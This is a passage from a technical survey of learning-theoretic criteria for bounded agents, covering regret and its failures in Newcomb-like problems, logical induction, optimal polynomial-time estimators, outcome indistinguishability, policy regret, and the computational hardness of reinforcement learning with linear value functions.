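Oesterheld and colleagues give another reason to avoid regret as a criterion. In their *Simplified Adversarial Offer*, option $a_0$ gives a reward of ½. Option $a_1$ gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses $a_0$, and 0 otherwise. No agent can know the value of both options and choose the better one, because whichever option it chooses is the worse one.

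A deterministic agent cannot have sublinear regret here. If it takes $a_0$ in a fraction $f$ of the rounds, it earns $f/2$ per round. In hindsight, "always $a_0$" would have earned ½ and "always $a_1$" would have earned $f$, since $a_1$ was worth 1 exactly when the agent took $a_0$. The regret per round is therefore

$$\max(½, f) - \frac{f}{2} \geq \frac{1}{4}.$$

Regret per round is smallest at $f = ½$, where the agent earns only ¼ per round. An agent that always takes $a_0$ earns ½ per round, the most that any deterministic agent can earn, but its regret per round is also ½. A BRIA learns to take $a_0$ almost always, because one hypothesis recommends $a_0$ with a promised reward of ½, and $a_0$ always pays that amount.

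Randomizing makes low regret possible. Suppose the environment predicts the agent by running a copy of it with separate random numbers. If the agent takes $a_0$ with probability $p$, the average reward for $a_1$ is $p$. At $p = ½$, both actions have an average reward of ½, so the expected regret is zero. The agent's average reward is higher at $p = ¾$, where it is $p/2 + (1-p)p = 0.5625$. But its regret is then 0.1875, so the policy with the highest average reward is still not the one with the least regret.

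In another example, minimizing regret leads to the lowest possible reward. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between options whose value depends on a prediction of the choice. Let $p$ now be the probability that the agent chooses $a_1$. Option $a_1$ is worth $¼ + p/2$, and $a_2$ is always worth $p/4$ more than that. The expected reward and regret per round are

$$\text{reward} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{p}{2} + \frac{p(1-p)}{4}, \qquad \text{regret} = \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

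Both increase with $p$. An agent that always chooses $a_1$ earns 0.75 per round and has a regret of 0.25, while one that always chooses $a_2$ earns 0.25 and has no regret. Switching from $a_1$ to $a_2$ would therefore eliminate an agent's regret but lower its total reward by 500 units over 1,000 rounds. If $a_2$ is instead worth as much as $a_1$, every agent has zero regret, including those that earn a third of what they could.

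Randomizing still has good practical uses. Hedge and follow-the-perturbed-leader depend on it, and random tests are unbiased for the same reason that randomized medical trials are. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomize, since an adversary would need to know the exact state of the machine and its inputs to predict its random numbers. But they object to making randomization a requirement of rationality, because some agents might not have access to it. The Newcomb example is the more serious problem for regret, since it arises even when the agent's random numbers are secret.

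The BRIA criterion, however, allows two BRIAs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other to learn either to cooperate or to defect, whereas regret-minimizing learners necessarily end up defecting. In games of this kind, the criterion guarantees each player only its *maximin* payoff, the most it can secure with a fixed choice whatever the other player does.

### Logical induction

A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the inductor sets prices at which it will buy or sell any number of shares, while a slow deductive process adds to a list of theorems. A *trader* is a program that, on day $n$, takes time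 polynomial in $n$ to produce a rule for buying and selling based on the prices so far.

A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that is logically consistent with the theorems listed so far. The trader *exploits* the market if, over time, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no polynomial-time trader exploit the market. For example, the price of "1 + 1 = 2" cannot stay at 50 cents, because a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once the theorem was listed.

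Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose a trader pays \$5 for ten shares in $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten in $\psi$ at 30 cents. Once "$\phi$ or $\psi$" appears on the list, the shares are worth at least \$10, even if nobody ever proves either statement. The prices must therefore eventually reflect logical relationships like this one. Similarly, if distant decimal digits of π are unpredictable, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

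A trader's orders must change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. Without this rule, a statement such as "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents" might have no stable price, because traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other. Garrabrant and colleagues use this continuity to construct their algorithm, which each day combines a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can make at most a tiny profit.

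The theorem gives no useful rate of learning. The price of every provable statement tends to \$1, but no computable function gives, for every provable statement and every margin, a day by which the price will be within that margin. With such a function, one could search for a proof of any given statement while checking whether its price met the deadlines. A proof would show that the statement was provable, and a missed deadline would show that it wasn't. This procedure would decide which statements are theorems, but no procedure can do that for a theory that can describe arbitrary computations.

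Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime" and does not choose what to think about. Kosoy later worked on metacognitive agents, which reason about their own computations. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also not a method for making decisions. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent can't simply use a logical inductor's probabilities to maximize expected reward, because this requires claims about actions the agent does not take. They conjecture that one could build BRIAs by combining logical inductors with randomized actions.

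Researchers have nevertheless found uses for the idea. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests that a bounded agent still searching for a proof could use such prices to estimate whether an opponent will cooperate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses bets by a bounded class of traders to train language models.

### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016), developed with Appel, Kosoy takes a more limited kind of question, one that a known computation could settle if there were time. A friend bets you at 10 to 1 that the number on a passing licence plate, 7614829, is not prime. You can't factor it in your head, but you can see that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. About 6% of numbers of this size are prime, and ruling out those three divisors raises the probability to a little over 20%, so you should accept. (You would lose, since the number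 is 271 × 28099.)

To make such probabilities precise, Kosoy considers questions $x$ drawn at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}^k$, where $k$ measures their size. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time estimator $P$ is *optimal* if, for every other polynomial-time estimator $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(x) - f(x))^2\big] \leq \mathbb{E}\big[(Q(x) - f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(k),$$

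where $\varepsilon$ is negligible in the basic version. The estimator may be wrong about many questions, provided that no other efficient program is noticeably more accurate on average. Under suitable conditions, optimal estimates behave like ordinary probabilities. Of the questions to which they assign about 30%, about 30% have the answer yes, and any two optimal estimators agree closely on average.

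This definition avoids the unfair comparison with a program that contains a secret key. Assuming one-way functions exist, Kosoy constructs questions for which the best efficient estimate is always ½, even though the answers are fully determined. This estimate is optimal because the competing estimators don't contain the key either.

Finding an optimal estimator can be hard, because one has to show that no efficient estimator does better. Kosoy proves that one exists for every problem if the estimator may use advice of logarithmic length. For each problem size, the advice is the best short program, which may be infeasible to find. If the problem is *samplable*, meaning one can efficiently generate random questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers, the estimator can find a good program by itself. It generates $\ell^4$ examples, runs every program of up to $\ell$ bits on them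 and uses the one with the lowest squared error.

This search takes polynomial time only if $\ell$ grows logarithmically. With 20-bit programs, there are about two million candidates and 160,000 examples, so testing every candidate on every example takes more than 300 billion runs. Like Hedge, the search runs every program, but on a smaller scale, which is feasible because the programs are so short.

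These existence theorems also use a weaker error term. Kosoy defines it so that giving the programs polynomially more resources reduces the error by at most an allowed amount. This can work because squared error cannot fall below zero, so the improvements must eventually become small. Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. For example, suppose all questions of size $k$ have the same answer but no fast program can work out which. At each size, either "always yes" or "always no" is perfect, and Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator would have to be almost perfect too.

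### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, require a predictor to pass tests. Suppose a program $\tilde p$ gives each patient $i$ a probability of surviving for five years. A test $A$ receives a patient's file and an outcome, and either accepts or rejects. The outcome is either the real one, $o_i$, or a simulated one, $\tilde o_i$, which is "survived" with probability $\tilde p(i)$. The predictor is *outcome-indistinguishable* for a class of tests if, for every $A$ in the class,

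$$\big|\Pr[A(i, o_i) \text{ accepts}] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde o_i) \text{ accepts}]\big| \leq \epsilon.$$

If half of the patients are certain to survive and the rest are certain to die, but no fast test can distinguish the two groups, a predictor that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival passes all fast tests. It is badly wrong about every patient, so passing does not mean that a predictor is close to the truth.

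To build such a predictor, one starts with any guess, looks for a test that it fails, and adjusts the predictions in the direction the test indicates. Each adjustment brings the predictor closer to the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount, so the procedure ends after about $1/\epsilon^2$ adjustments. If the tests are circuits of size $s$ that also take the prediction for the patient in question as input, the finished predictor has size $O(s/\epsilon^2)$, no matter how complicated the real process is.

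The size grows much faster if a test may also use predictions about $q$ other patients, because each new version of the predictor may then contain $q$ copies of the previous one. The bound becomes $s \cdot q^{O(1/\epsilon^2)}$. With $q = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the second factor is $10^{100}$ even if the hidden constant is 1. Assuming that a standard graph-counting problem is as hard as it seems, Dwork and colleagues prove that a predictor must sometimes take far longer to run than all the tests it has to pass. Their proof uses tests that check the predictor's answers to hard questions against its answers to easier ones. Like a BRIA, this predictor must use more computation than the programs it has to satisfy, but the gap is far larger than the slowly growing factor a BRIA needs.

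Even a small predictor can be infeasible to find. If the class of tests in the hidden-key prediction problem contains all circuits of moderate size, one of them has the key built in and accepts an outcome only if it equals $F_k(i)$. Real outcomes always pass this test, whereas outcomes simulated with a constant probability of ½ pass only half the time. The function $F_k$ itself is a good predictor, but finding a good predictor from examples would break the pseudorandom function. The straightforward construction tries every test in the class, so, like Hedge, it is feasible only for small classes.

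### From beliefs to reward

The four criteria differ in what they guarantee and in what they leave open about time.

| Criterion | Guarantee | When it holds | Computing cost | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundedly rational inductive agent | average reward at least what a reliable hypothesis promises | in the limit | slightly more than the hypotheses' time limit | reward |
| Logical inductor | no polynomial-time trader makes unlimited gains at limited risk | in the limit, with no computable rate | computable but impractical | beliefs |
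| Optimal polynomial-time estimator | squared error close to that of any efficient estimator | for large problems | polynomial if samplable, otherwise may need advice | beliefs |
| Outcome indistinguishability | no test in the class has an advantage above $\epsilon$ | after about $1/\epsilon^2$ adjustments | size $O(s/\epsilon^2)$ for simple tests, but the search can be infeasible | beliefs |

Only the BRIA criterion concerns reward directly, but under some conditions good beliefs lead to good decisions. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) describes *omniprediction*, in which a single forecaster serves many decision makers with different losses. Each decision maker treats the forecast as the true probability and takes the action that would then be best. The aim is sublinear regret for all of them at once.

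*An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) connects this aim with outcome indistinguishability through *multicalibration*. A forecaster is multicalibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies within each of many overlapping groups, not just overall. For suitably chosen groups, a multicalibration error of at most $E$ over $T$ rounds guarantees an omniprediction error of at most $2E$. The forecaster is oracle-efficient whenever the underlying online learning problem is. But the decision makers' regret is calculated by comparing actions on the outcomes that actually occurred. If a forecast or a decision changes the outcome, as in the Newcomb example, decision makers may again have low regret of this kind and still receive low reward.

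## Competing with policies whose actions change later situations

The regret bounds for Hedge, follow-the-perturbed-leader and contextual bandits assume that the learner's actions do not change the situations it faces later, but most agents' actions do. A robot that takes a step sees a different scene, and a shop that raises its prices has different customers the next week. For such agents, what another policy "would have earned" depends on whether we evaluate it in the situations the learner's actions produced or in those its own actions would have produced.

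### Policy regret

Suppose a café owner chooses each day between good and cheap ingredients. Customers remember yesterday's meal, so the day's profit depends on both days' choices:

| | Good today | Cheap today |
|---|---|---|
| Good yesterday | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cheap yesterday | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Always buying good ingredients earns 0.8 a day, and always buying cheap ones earns 0.2. Ordinary regret compares the options on each day given the situation the owner actually faced that day. An owner who always buys cheap ingredients has no regret, because on every day after the first, good ingredients would have earned 0.1 instead of 0.2. An owner who always buys good ones has a regret of 0.1 a day. A learner that minimizes ordinary regret therefore ends up buying cheap ingredients and earning a quarter of the possible profit. Low regret also went with low reward in the Newcomb example, but that example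 required an environment that predicts the agent, while this one only requires an environment that responds to the agent's past actions.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that a learner can achieve low ordinary regret by "learning how to make its competitors look bad". They define *policy regret*, which credits each comparison policy with the situations its own actions would have produced. Let $r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ be the reward in round $t$ after the whole sequence of actions so far. The policy regret against a set $\mathcal{C}$ of action sequences is

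$$\max_{y \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y_1, \dots, y_t) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)\right].$$

Policy regret equals ordinary regret if past actions have no effect on later situations. In the café example, always buying cheap has a policy regret of about 0.6 a day, and always buying good has none. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts to the learner.

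No learner can guarantee low policy regret in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this by choosing an action that the learner takes in the first round with some probability $p > 0$. Every later reward is 0 if the learner takes that action and 1 if it doesn't. The learner loses about $pT$ on average compared with a policy that starts differently. Its ordinary regret is zero because all actions are equally good from the second round on.

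A guarantee is possible if the environment remembers only the last $m$ actions. The learner takes each action for a batch of $b > m$ rounds and passes the average reward to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if it came from a single round. Only the first $m$ rounds of a batch still depend on earlier batches. If the bandit algorithm has regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret against any constant action is at most

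$$b \cdot R(T/b) + \frac{mT}{b} + b.$$

With a standard bandit algorithm, whose regret is of order $\sqrt{J}$, the best batch size gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. In the café, where $m = 1$, the paper's constants for a million days give batches of 47 days and policy regret of at most about 43,000, or 0.043 a day. A batch of good ingredients averages at least 0.785, even after cheap ones, and a cheap batch averages at most 0.215, so the batch averages now show which choice is better.

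### An agent with a limited summary of the past

The effects of an action often last longer than a few rounds, and good policies rarely repeat one action forever. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2022), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, allow the environment to depend on the entire history and never to restart. Let $\lambda_\pi$ be the long-run average reward of a policy $\pi$ that acts from the beginning, with each reward between 0 and 1. Regret against $\pi$ is

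$$\text{Reg}_\pi(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\lambda_\pi - R_t)\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the learner's reward. Like policy regret, this credits $\pi$ with the situations that $\pi$ itself would create.

The agent cannot store its whole history, so it keeps a summary called the *situational state*, which a fixed rule updates from the previous summary, the latest action and the latest observation. An agent that plays video games might use the last few frames. The full *agent state* also contains the agent's reward estimates, its counts of past actions and a clock.

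Dong and colleagues use the example of a service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs \$0.50, while slow service is free and finishes with probability ½ in each step. If none of the last dozen customers needed more than one step, a new customer arrives as soon as the station is free. Otherwise, a customer arrives with probability of about 0.1 per step. Always choosing fast service earns \$0.50 per step, and always choosing slow service earns about \$0.09.

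Trying fast service on a few customers does not reveal this. If the agent uses it 10% of the time, the chance that twelve customers in a row get through in one step is still below 0.1%, so the agent mainly sees the extra cost. Dong and colleagues show that an agent experimenting this way and following the estimated slope stays with slow service. Their own agent learned to do better in simulation, although its situational state records only whether a customer is present.

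Their guarantee depends on two quantities. The first is the *reward averaging time* $\tau_\pi$ of a policy, the smallest number such that, for every history $h$ and every length of time $T$,

$$|\lambda_\pi(h, T) - \lambda_\pi| \leq \frac{\tau_\pi}{T},$$

where $\lambda_\pi(h,T)$ is the policy's expected average reward over $T$ steps if it takes over after $h$. In other words, the past can change the policy's total reward by at most $\tau_\pi$ from what its long-run average implies. If a policy of always-fast service takes over a station with a bad reputation, it must first serve twelve customers who arrive about ten steps apart. Over those 120 steps it earns about \$6 instead of \$60, so its averaging time is about 54.

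The second quantity is the *distortion*, which measures what the summary leaves out. Two histories can lead to the same situational state but have different expected future rewards. For a planning horizon of $L$ steps, let $Q_L(h,a)$ be the highest expected total reward after history $h$ and action $a$, where each further step multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma = 1 - 1/L$. The distortion $\Delta_L$ is the largest difference in $Q_L(h,a)$ between two histories with the same situational state, taken over all such pairs and all actions $a$. The theorem uses $\bar\Delta_\tau$, the largest distortion over all horizons of at least $\tau$ steps.

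### Optimistic Q-learning and its guarantee

The agent keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward for each situational state $s$ and action $a$. It also counts how often it has taken $a$ in $s$, written $N(s,a)$. At each step it proceeds as follows:

1. Take the action with the highest estimate in the current state $s$.
2. Observe the reward $r$ and the new state $s'$, and increase $N(s,a)$ by 1.
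3. Move $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') + \beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, but never above $L$.

The last term in step 3 is a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried, and $\beta$ sets its size. All estimates start high, so the agent keeps trying an action until experience lowers that action's estimate. At steps 20, 40, 80 and so on, the agent sets $L$ to the fifth root of the step number, raises all estimates by the increase in $L$, and resets the counts. It plans about 15 steps ahead after a million steps and about 88 steps ahead after $10^{10}$.

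Let $\tilde\pi$ be the best policy that chooses actions from the situational state alone. If its averaging time is finite, then

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{\text{Reg}(T)}{T} \leq 4 \bar\Delta_{\tau_{\tilde\pi}},$$

where the regret is against all policies, including those that use the full history. The number of states in the environment does not appear. If $\tau_{\tilde\pi}$ is infinite, as it can be when some mistakes are irreversible, the theorem guarantees nothing.

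Some loss from distortion is unavoidable. Suppose an agent with two actions earns 1 whenever it switches actions, but has only one situational state and so cannot remember its last action. The distortion is 1. Always taking the same action earns 0 per step, tossing a coin earns ½ on average, and alternating earns 1. Some planning methods that know the environment's dynamics can lose about $\tau$ times the distortion per step, so a constant factor of 4 is an improvement.

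Small distortion is nevertheless a strong requirement, because distortion is a difference in *total* reward, whereas the guarantee limits the loss *per step*. At a horizon of 1,000 steps, totals can approach 1,000, and the situational state must determine them to within 0.01 to guarantee a loss of at most 0.04 per step. At the service station, the reputation can be good or bad in the same situational state, and the difference is worth about \$54. The guarantee is then far too weak to be informative, even though the agent does well there in simulation.

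### How long the agent takes

With $S$ situational states, $A$ actions and no distortion, Dong and colleagues bound the regret against all policies, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$(\sqrt{SA} + \tau_{\tilde\pi})\, T^{4/5} + SA\, T^{1/5} + \tau_{\tilde\pi}^5.$$

With 100 situational states, 10 actions and an averaging time of 10, $\sqrt{1000} + 10$ is about 41.6. Dividing the first term by $T$ then gives about $41.6 \cdot T^{-1/5}$ per step, which is about 0.42 at $T = 10^{10}$ and 0.04 at $T = 10^{15}$. The other two terms are negligible.

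However, the constants matter a great deal. In the full theorem, the first term is $(120\sqrt{SA \ln(2T^2)} + 5\tau_{\tilde\pi})\,T^{4/5}$. At $10^{10}$ steps, the bound is therefore about 260 per step, although no agent can lose more than 1 per step. It falls below 1 only near $10^{23}$ steps, which would take about three million years at a billion steps per second. Dong and colleagues call regret bounds of this kind "very weak" and say that they "do not offer accurate predictions of realized performance". At the service station, the version of the agent they analyze learns very slowly. The successful simulation used much smaller bonuses and did not reset the counts.

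The exponent 4/5 comes from choosing a planning horizon that balances two sources of regret. Learning with a horizon of $L$ steps adds regret of order $L^{3/2}\sqrt{SAT}$, because distant rewards are harder to estimate. Judging a policy over only $L$ steps can also misstate its average reward by $\tau_\pi / L$, which adds up to $\tau_\pi T/L$ over $T$ steps. At $L = T^{1/5}$, both terms grow as $T^{4/5}$.

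This also explains how the agent comes to match policies that take longer to evaluate. At $T = 10^{10}$, $T^{1/5}$ is 100, so the error from the horizon is about 0.1 per step against a policy with an averaging time of 10, but about 1 against one with an averaging time of 100. At $10^{15}$ steps, the error against the second policy has fallen to 0.1. Matching policies with a tenfold longer averaging time thus takes about 100,000 times as many steps. Dong and colleagues suspect that a better agent could reduce this factor to 1,000, but no further in the worst case.

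The result is an unusual substitute for bounded optimality because it places no limit on the computing time of the comparison policies. The learner needs only a few operations in most steps, but the designer must supply a summary that already contains nearly everything relevant. The bound is also polynomial in the number of situational states rather than in the number of bits that describe one. For a 30-bit summary and 10 actions, the bound (ignoring constants) stays above 0.1 per step until about $10^{30}$ steps.

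### Finding the best policy in a given class

In *agnostic policy learning*, the learner receives a class $\Pi$ of policies instead of a summary. It usually acts in episodes of $H$ steps that each start afresh, with a total reward between 0 and 1 per episode, and must return a policy whose expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best in $\Pi$. The results below count episodes or simulator calls and ignore computing time.

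One round of full feedback tests every policy if they all face the same situations, but when actions change later situations, an episode directly tests only the policies that would have taken the same actions. The learner can try each policy separately, which takes on the order of $|\Pi|/\epsilon^2$ episodes. It can also act at random and reuse the episodes whose actions match a given policy's, but with two actions and 20 steps, only about one episode in a million matches.

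Kearns, Mansour and Ng showed in 1999 that a simulator lets a learner reuse data much more efficiently. The learner simulates every action from the starting state, then every action from each resulting state, and so on for $H$ steps. Every deterministic policy follows exactly one path through this *trajectory tree*, so one tree gives an unbiased estimate of the value of every policy. For $2^{100}$ policies and $\epsilon = 0.1$, about 15,000 trees are enough for 95% confidence. But a full tree with two actions per state and 20 steps has about a million leaves.

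In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) observe that the tree needs only the branches that some policy in $\Pi$ would follow. They define the *spanning capacity* of $\Pi$ as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at a single step of any deterministic environment. Suppose $\Pi$ is the class of policies that each take action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. Its spanning capacity is only $H + 1$, however many states there are, because each policy can leave the common path at most once. With 20 steps, the tree needs at most 21 branches at any depth instead of a million.

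The number of simulator calls needed is proportional to the spanning capacity, up to a factor of about $H \log |\Pi|$. It must grow at least in proportion to the spanning capacity because an environment's only reward could be at any one of the reachable pairs.

The class of all short, fast programs has a very large spanning capacity. A program slightly longer than $H$ bits can store any sequence of $H$ yes-or-no actions, so the class reaches all $2^H$ leaves of the tree. If the environment is a combination lock with 100 two-way switches, a short program can open it at once, but a learner needs about $2^{99}$ attempts on average to find the combination. Unlimited computing time would not help, unlike in the hidden-key prediction problem, because the learner has too little data. Even simple geometric classes can have this difficulty. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that linear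 policies in two dimensions can require a number of samples exponential in $H$, because these policies can imitate threshold rules on arbitrarily many states.

### Resets and simulators

Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity is not enough. Jia and colleagues construct an environment that presents one of $2^{2H}$ combination locks at random in each episode. A few of the locks reward the right policy, but the learner almost never sees the same lock twice, so it cannot find out where an attempt went wrong. With a simulator, it could return to the same lock. Their positive result also requires a *sunflower* property, under which each policy behaves like one of a few core policies unless it passes through a small set of special states. The learner can then collect most of its data with the core policies and explore the special states separately.

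*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) shows that a large spanning capacity can make learning hard even in a favourable environment, and even for learners that can simulate any action in any state. The environment it constructs is favourable in that a single distribution over states covers everything the policies visit to within a factor of 2. But each hidden state of a combination lock appears as a different, random-looking observation every time, and only an exponentially small share of the possible observations belong to the correct path. A deterministic learner that must return a policy from the class needs exponentially many samples because it cannot find these observations.

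Access to a good starting distribution doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Suppose resets put the learner on the correct path with probability ¼, on a decoy path with probability ¼, and in a failed state with probability ½. The right actions earn 1 on the correct path and 0 on the decoy path, while a failed state yields ½ on average. The right actions therefore earn $¼ \cdot 1 + ¼ \cdot 0 + ½ \cdot ½ = ½$ on average, the same as wrong actions. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that the number of samples needed is again exponential in the worst case.

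If the learner can start from such a distribution and return to any state it has already seen, it can try several continuations from the same observation and tell the correct path from the decoy. For environments with few hidden states, each with its own set of observations, Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only polynomially many samples if the starting distribution covers every possible transition well. The algorithm builds a small artificial environment in which every policy in the class has nearly the same value as in the real one. Choosing the best policy there requires no further data, but it can still require a search through the whole class.

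These forms of access are realistic for a game or a simulated robot. An agent that acts only in the real world usually cannot return to an earlier state to see what another action would have done.

### Improving on a set of given policies

The problem is easier when the learner starts with a few competent policies. In *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024) give the learner $K$ policies and try to match a *max-following* policy. In each state, this policy takes the action of whichever of the $K$ policies would earn the most from there on. It is at least as good as the best of them, and sometimes much better. In a corridor of three positions where each move earns 1, a policy that always goes left and one that always goes right each get stuck after at most two moves, while a max-following policy turns round at the ends and earns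 1 at every step.

The learner does not know how much each policy would earn from a given state, but it has a regression oracle that can estimate this. Its algorithm, *MaxIteration*, builds the new policy one step at a time:

1. Follow the new policy as far as it exists, to sample the states that it reaches.
2. For each of the $K$ given policies, ask the oracle to estimate the future reward from these states.
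3. For the next step, define the new policy to follow whichever given policy has the highest estimate. Repeat until all $H$ steps are complete.

This takes about $HK$ oracle calls. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best given policy, minus an error of order $\epsilon$. But the estimates must have a mean squared error of order $\epsilon^3/(KH^4)$. For 10 policies, 100 steps and $\epsilon = 1$, where the total reward can be as high as 100, this is about $10^{-9}$ before constants. The number of calls is proportional to $K$, so the method would be as slow as Hedge if the given policies were all $2^{100}$ programs of 100 bits.

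A max-following policy can also fall far short of the optimum. In another example, one policy earns a tiny reward from the starting state and the others earn nothing. Max-following takes the tiny reward and then earns nothing more, although a combination of the other policies' actions would earn nearly 1 per step. It misses this combination because none of the given policies, followed alone, benefits from the first move. Competing with the optimum instead would be subject to cryptographic hardness results, even with a regression oracle of this kind.

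Hussing and colleagues tested a simplified version on simulated robot arms, with neural networks as the oracle. In each experiment, they combined policies for two old tasks to perform a new one. For example, they combined a policy for throwing a box away with one for pushing a plate to push a box. The combined policy always did at least as well as the better of the two, and sometimes completed a task that neither could do alone. Combining the policies also improved performance more than training the better one further with the same amount of data, though they expect much longer training would overtake the combined policy.

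## Computational barriers in reinforcement learning

Most guarantees for agnostic policy learning do not account for computing time. The hidden-key argument rules out a fast learner for the class of all short, fast programs. Similar barriers exist for much more restricted problems, including some that theorists singled out because they can be solved with little data.

### Linear value functions

The simplest setting is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the agent sees the current state, and the next state depends only on that state and the agent's action. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected total reward that any policy can obtain from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest after first taking action $a$ in $s$. A common assumption for large environments is that both functions are linear, meaning that each state or state-action pair has a known list of $d$ numbers, its *features*,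 and its value is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights.

Under this assumption, a learner needs only polynomially many samples in $d$, however many states there are. However, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can find a good policy unless NP = RP. RP consists of the yes-or-no problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes. Few theorists expect it to contain all of NP, and NP ≠ RP is a weaker assumption than the existence of one-way functions. The result holds even if there are only two actions, transitions are deterministic, the learner can query any state, and it only has to find a policy whose total reward is within ¼ of the optimum.

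The proof turns a logic puzzle into an environment. The puzzle is a formula with $v$ yes-or-no variables and many clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_4$ or $x_7$", that has at most one satisfying assignment $w^*$. Valiant and Vazirani showed that a fast randomized algorithm for such puzzles would imply NP = RP. The environment, in a version with three actions, works as follows:

1. Each state is an assignment of values to the variables, together with the number of steps taken so far.
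2. In each step, the agent gets a clause that the current assignment violates and must flip one of its three variables. Since $w^*$ satisfies the clause, at least one of the flips brings the assignment closer to $w^*$.
3. The episode ends when the agent reaches $w^*$ or after $H$ steps, and the reward is then either 1 or 0.

The probability of a reward of 1 has to make the value functions linear without helping the agent to find $w^*$. If the episode ends after $l$ steps with $\delta$ variables still wrong, a suitable probability is

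$$\left(1 - \frac{l + \delta}{H + v}\right)^r.$$

A correct flip raises $l$ by 1 and lowers $\delta$ by 1, so it leaves this number unchanged, and a wrong flip reduces it. The formula therefore also gives $V^*$ for every earlier state. This formula is a polynomial of degree $r$ in the step count and the bits of the assignment, so it is linear in features that are products of up to $r$ of these quantities, with unknown weights that depend on $w^*$.

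Suppose $r = 16$ and $H = v^4$, which gives at most about $v^{16}$ features. A policy that knows $w^*$ reaches it within $v$ steps and earns almost 1. An agent that never finds $w^*$ receives a reward with probability below $v^{-48}$, so if it takes $d^2 \approx v^{32}$ steps, it will almost certainly see only zeros. For an algorithm that takes $d^q$ steps, longer episodes with $H = v^{q+2}$ have the same effect, but $r$ must then be at least $q + 2$ because the theorem covers only episodes of at most about $d$ steps. One can therefore run the learner on a puzzle without knowing the solution, by giving a reward of 0 for every episode that doesn't find it. If the learner worked in polynomial time, it would solve the puzzle.

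In this environment, the program with $w^*$ written into it is short and fast, so a fast learner can have a regret of nearly 1 per episode against the class of short, fast programs. Unlike in the hidden-key problem, no information is missing, because the formula determines $w^*$. A proposed solution is also quick to check.

The proof depends on the random rewards. If the environment gave the tiny expected reward directly instead of a random one, the agent could calculate its distance from $w^*$ after a single failure. When both rewards and transitions are deterministic, a known algorithm takes only $O(dH)$ time. It may also help to assume that the best action in each state is noticeably better than the others. This assumption would exclude the construction, because a wrong flip in the example with $v = 100$ reduces the value by only about $3 \times 10^{-7}$.

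A sufficiently patient learner would eventually receive rewards at the end of failed episodes and learn from them. The 2022 construction can therefore show only that the required time is slightly more than polynomial, at least about $d^{\log d/\log\log d}$. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a much stronger limit. They assume the *randomized exponential time hypothesis*, according to which no randomized algorithm solves every such puzzle with $v$ variables in less than $2^{cv}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$. It follows that no algorithm finds a good policy in time

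$$\exp\big(\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/4})\big),$$

up to log factors in the exponent.

This requires rewards that are exponentially small after a failure, but an exponential function of the distance to $w^*$ is not linear in a small number of features. The construction therefore divides the episode into rounds. In each round, the agent goes through the variables and decides which to flip, and the expected reward shrinks by a factor that is a low-degree polynomial in the number of flips. After many rounds, the product of these factors is exponentially small. However, an agent that knows $w^*$ can finish within one round, so its expected reward contains only one factor that is not already fixed. Each round begins with violated clauses in which the agent has to flip a variable, so it cannot keep its reward high by flipping nothing.

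The best known algorithms take time $\exp(\min(d, \sqrt{H}))$, up to log factors in the exponent, where $d$ is the number of features. Kane and colleagues give a lower bound that nearly matches the $\sqrt{H}$ exponent when $d$ is at least $H^{\log H}$, but it remains open whether the same limit holds when $d$ is polynomial in $H$.

### Exploration with a regression oracle

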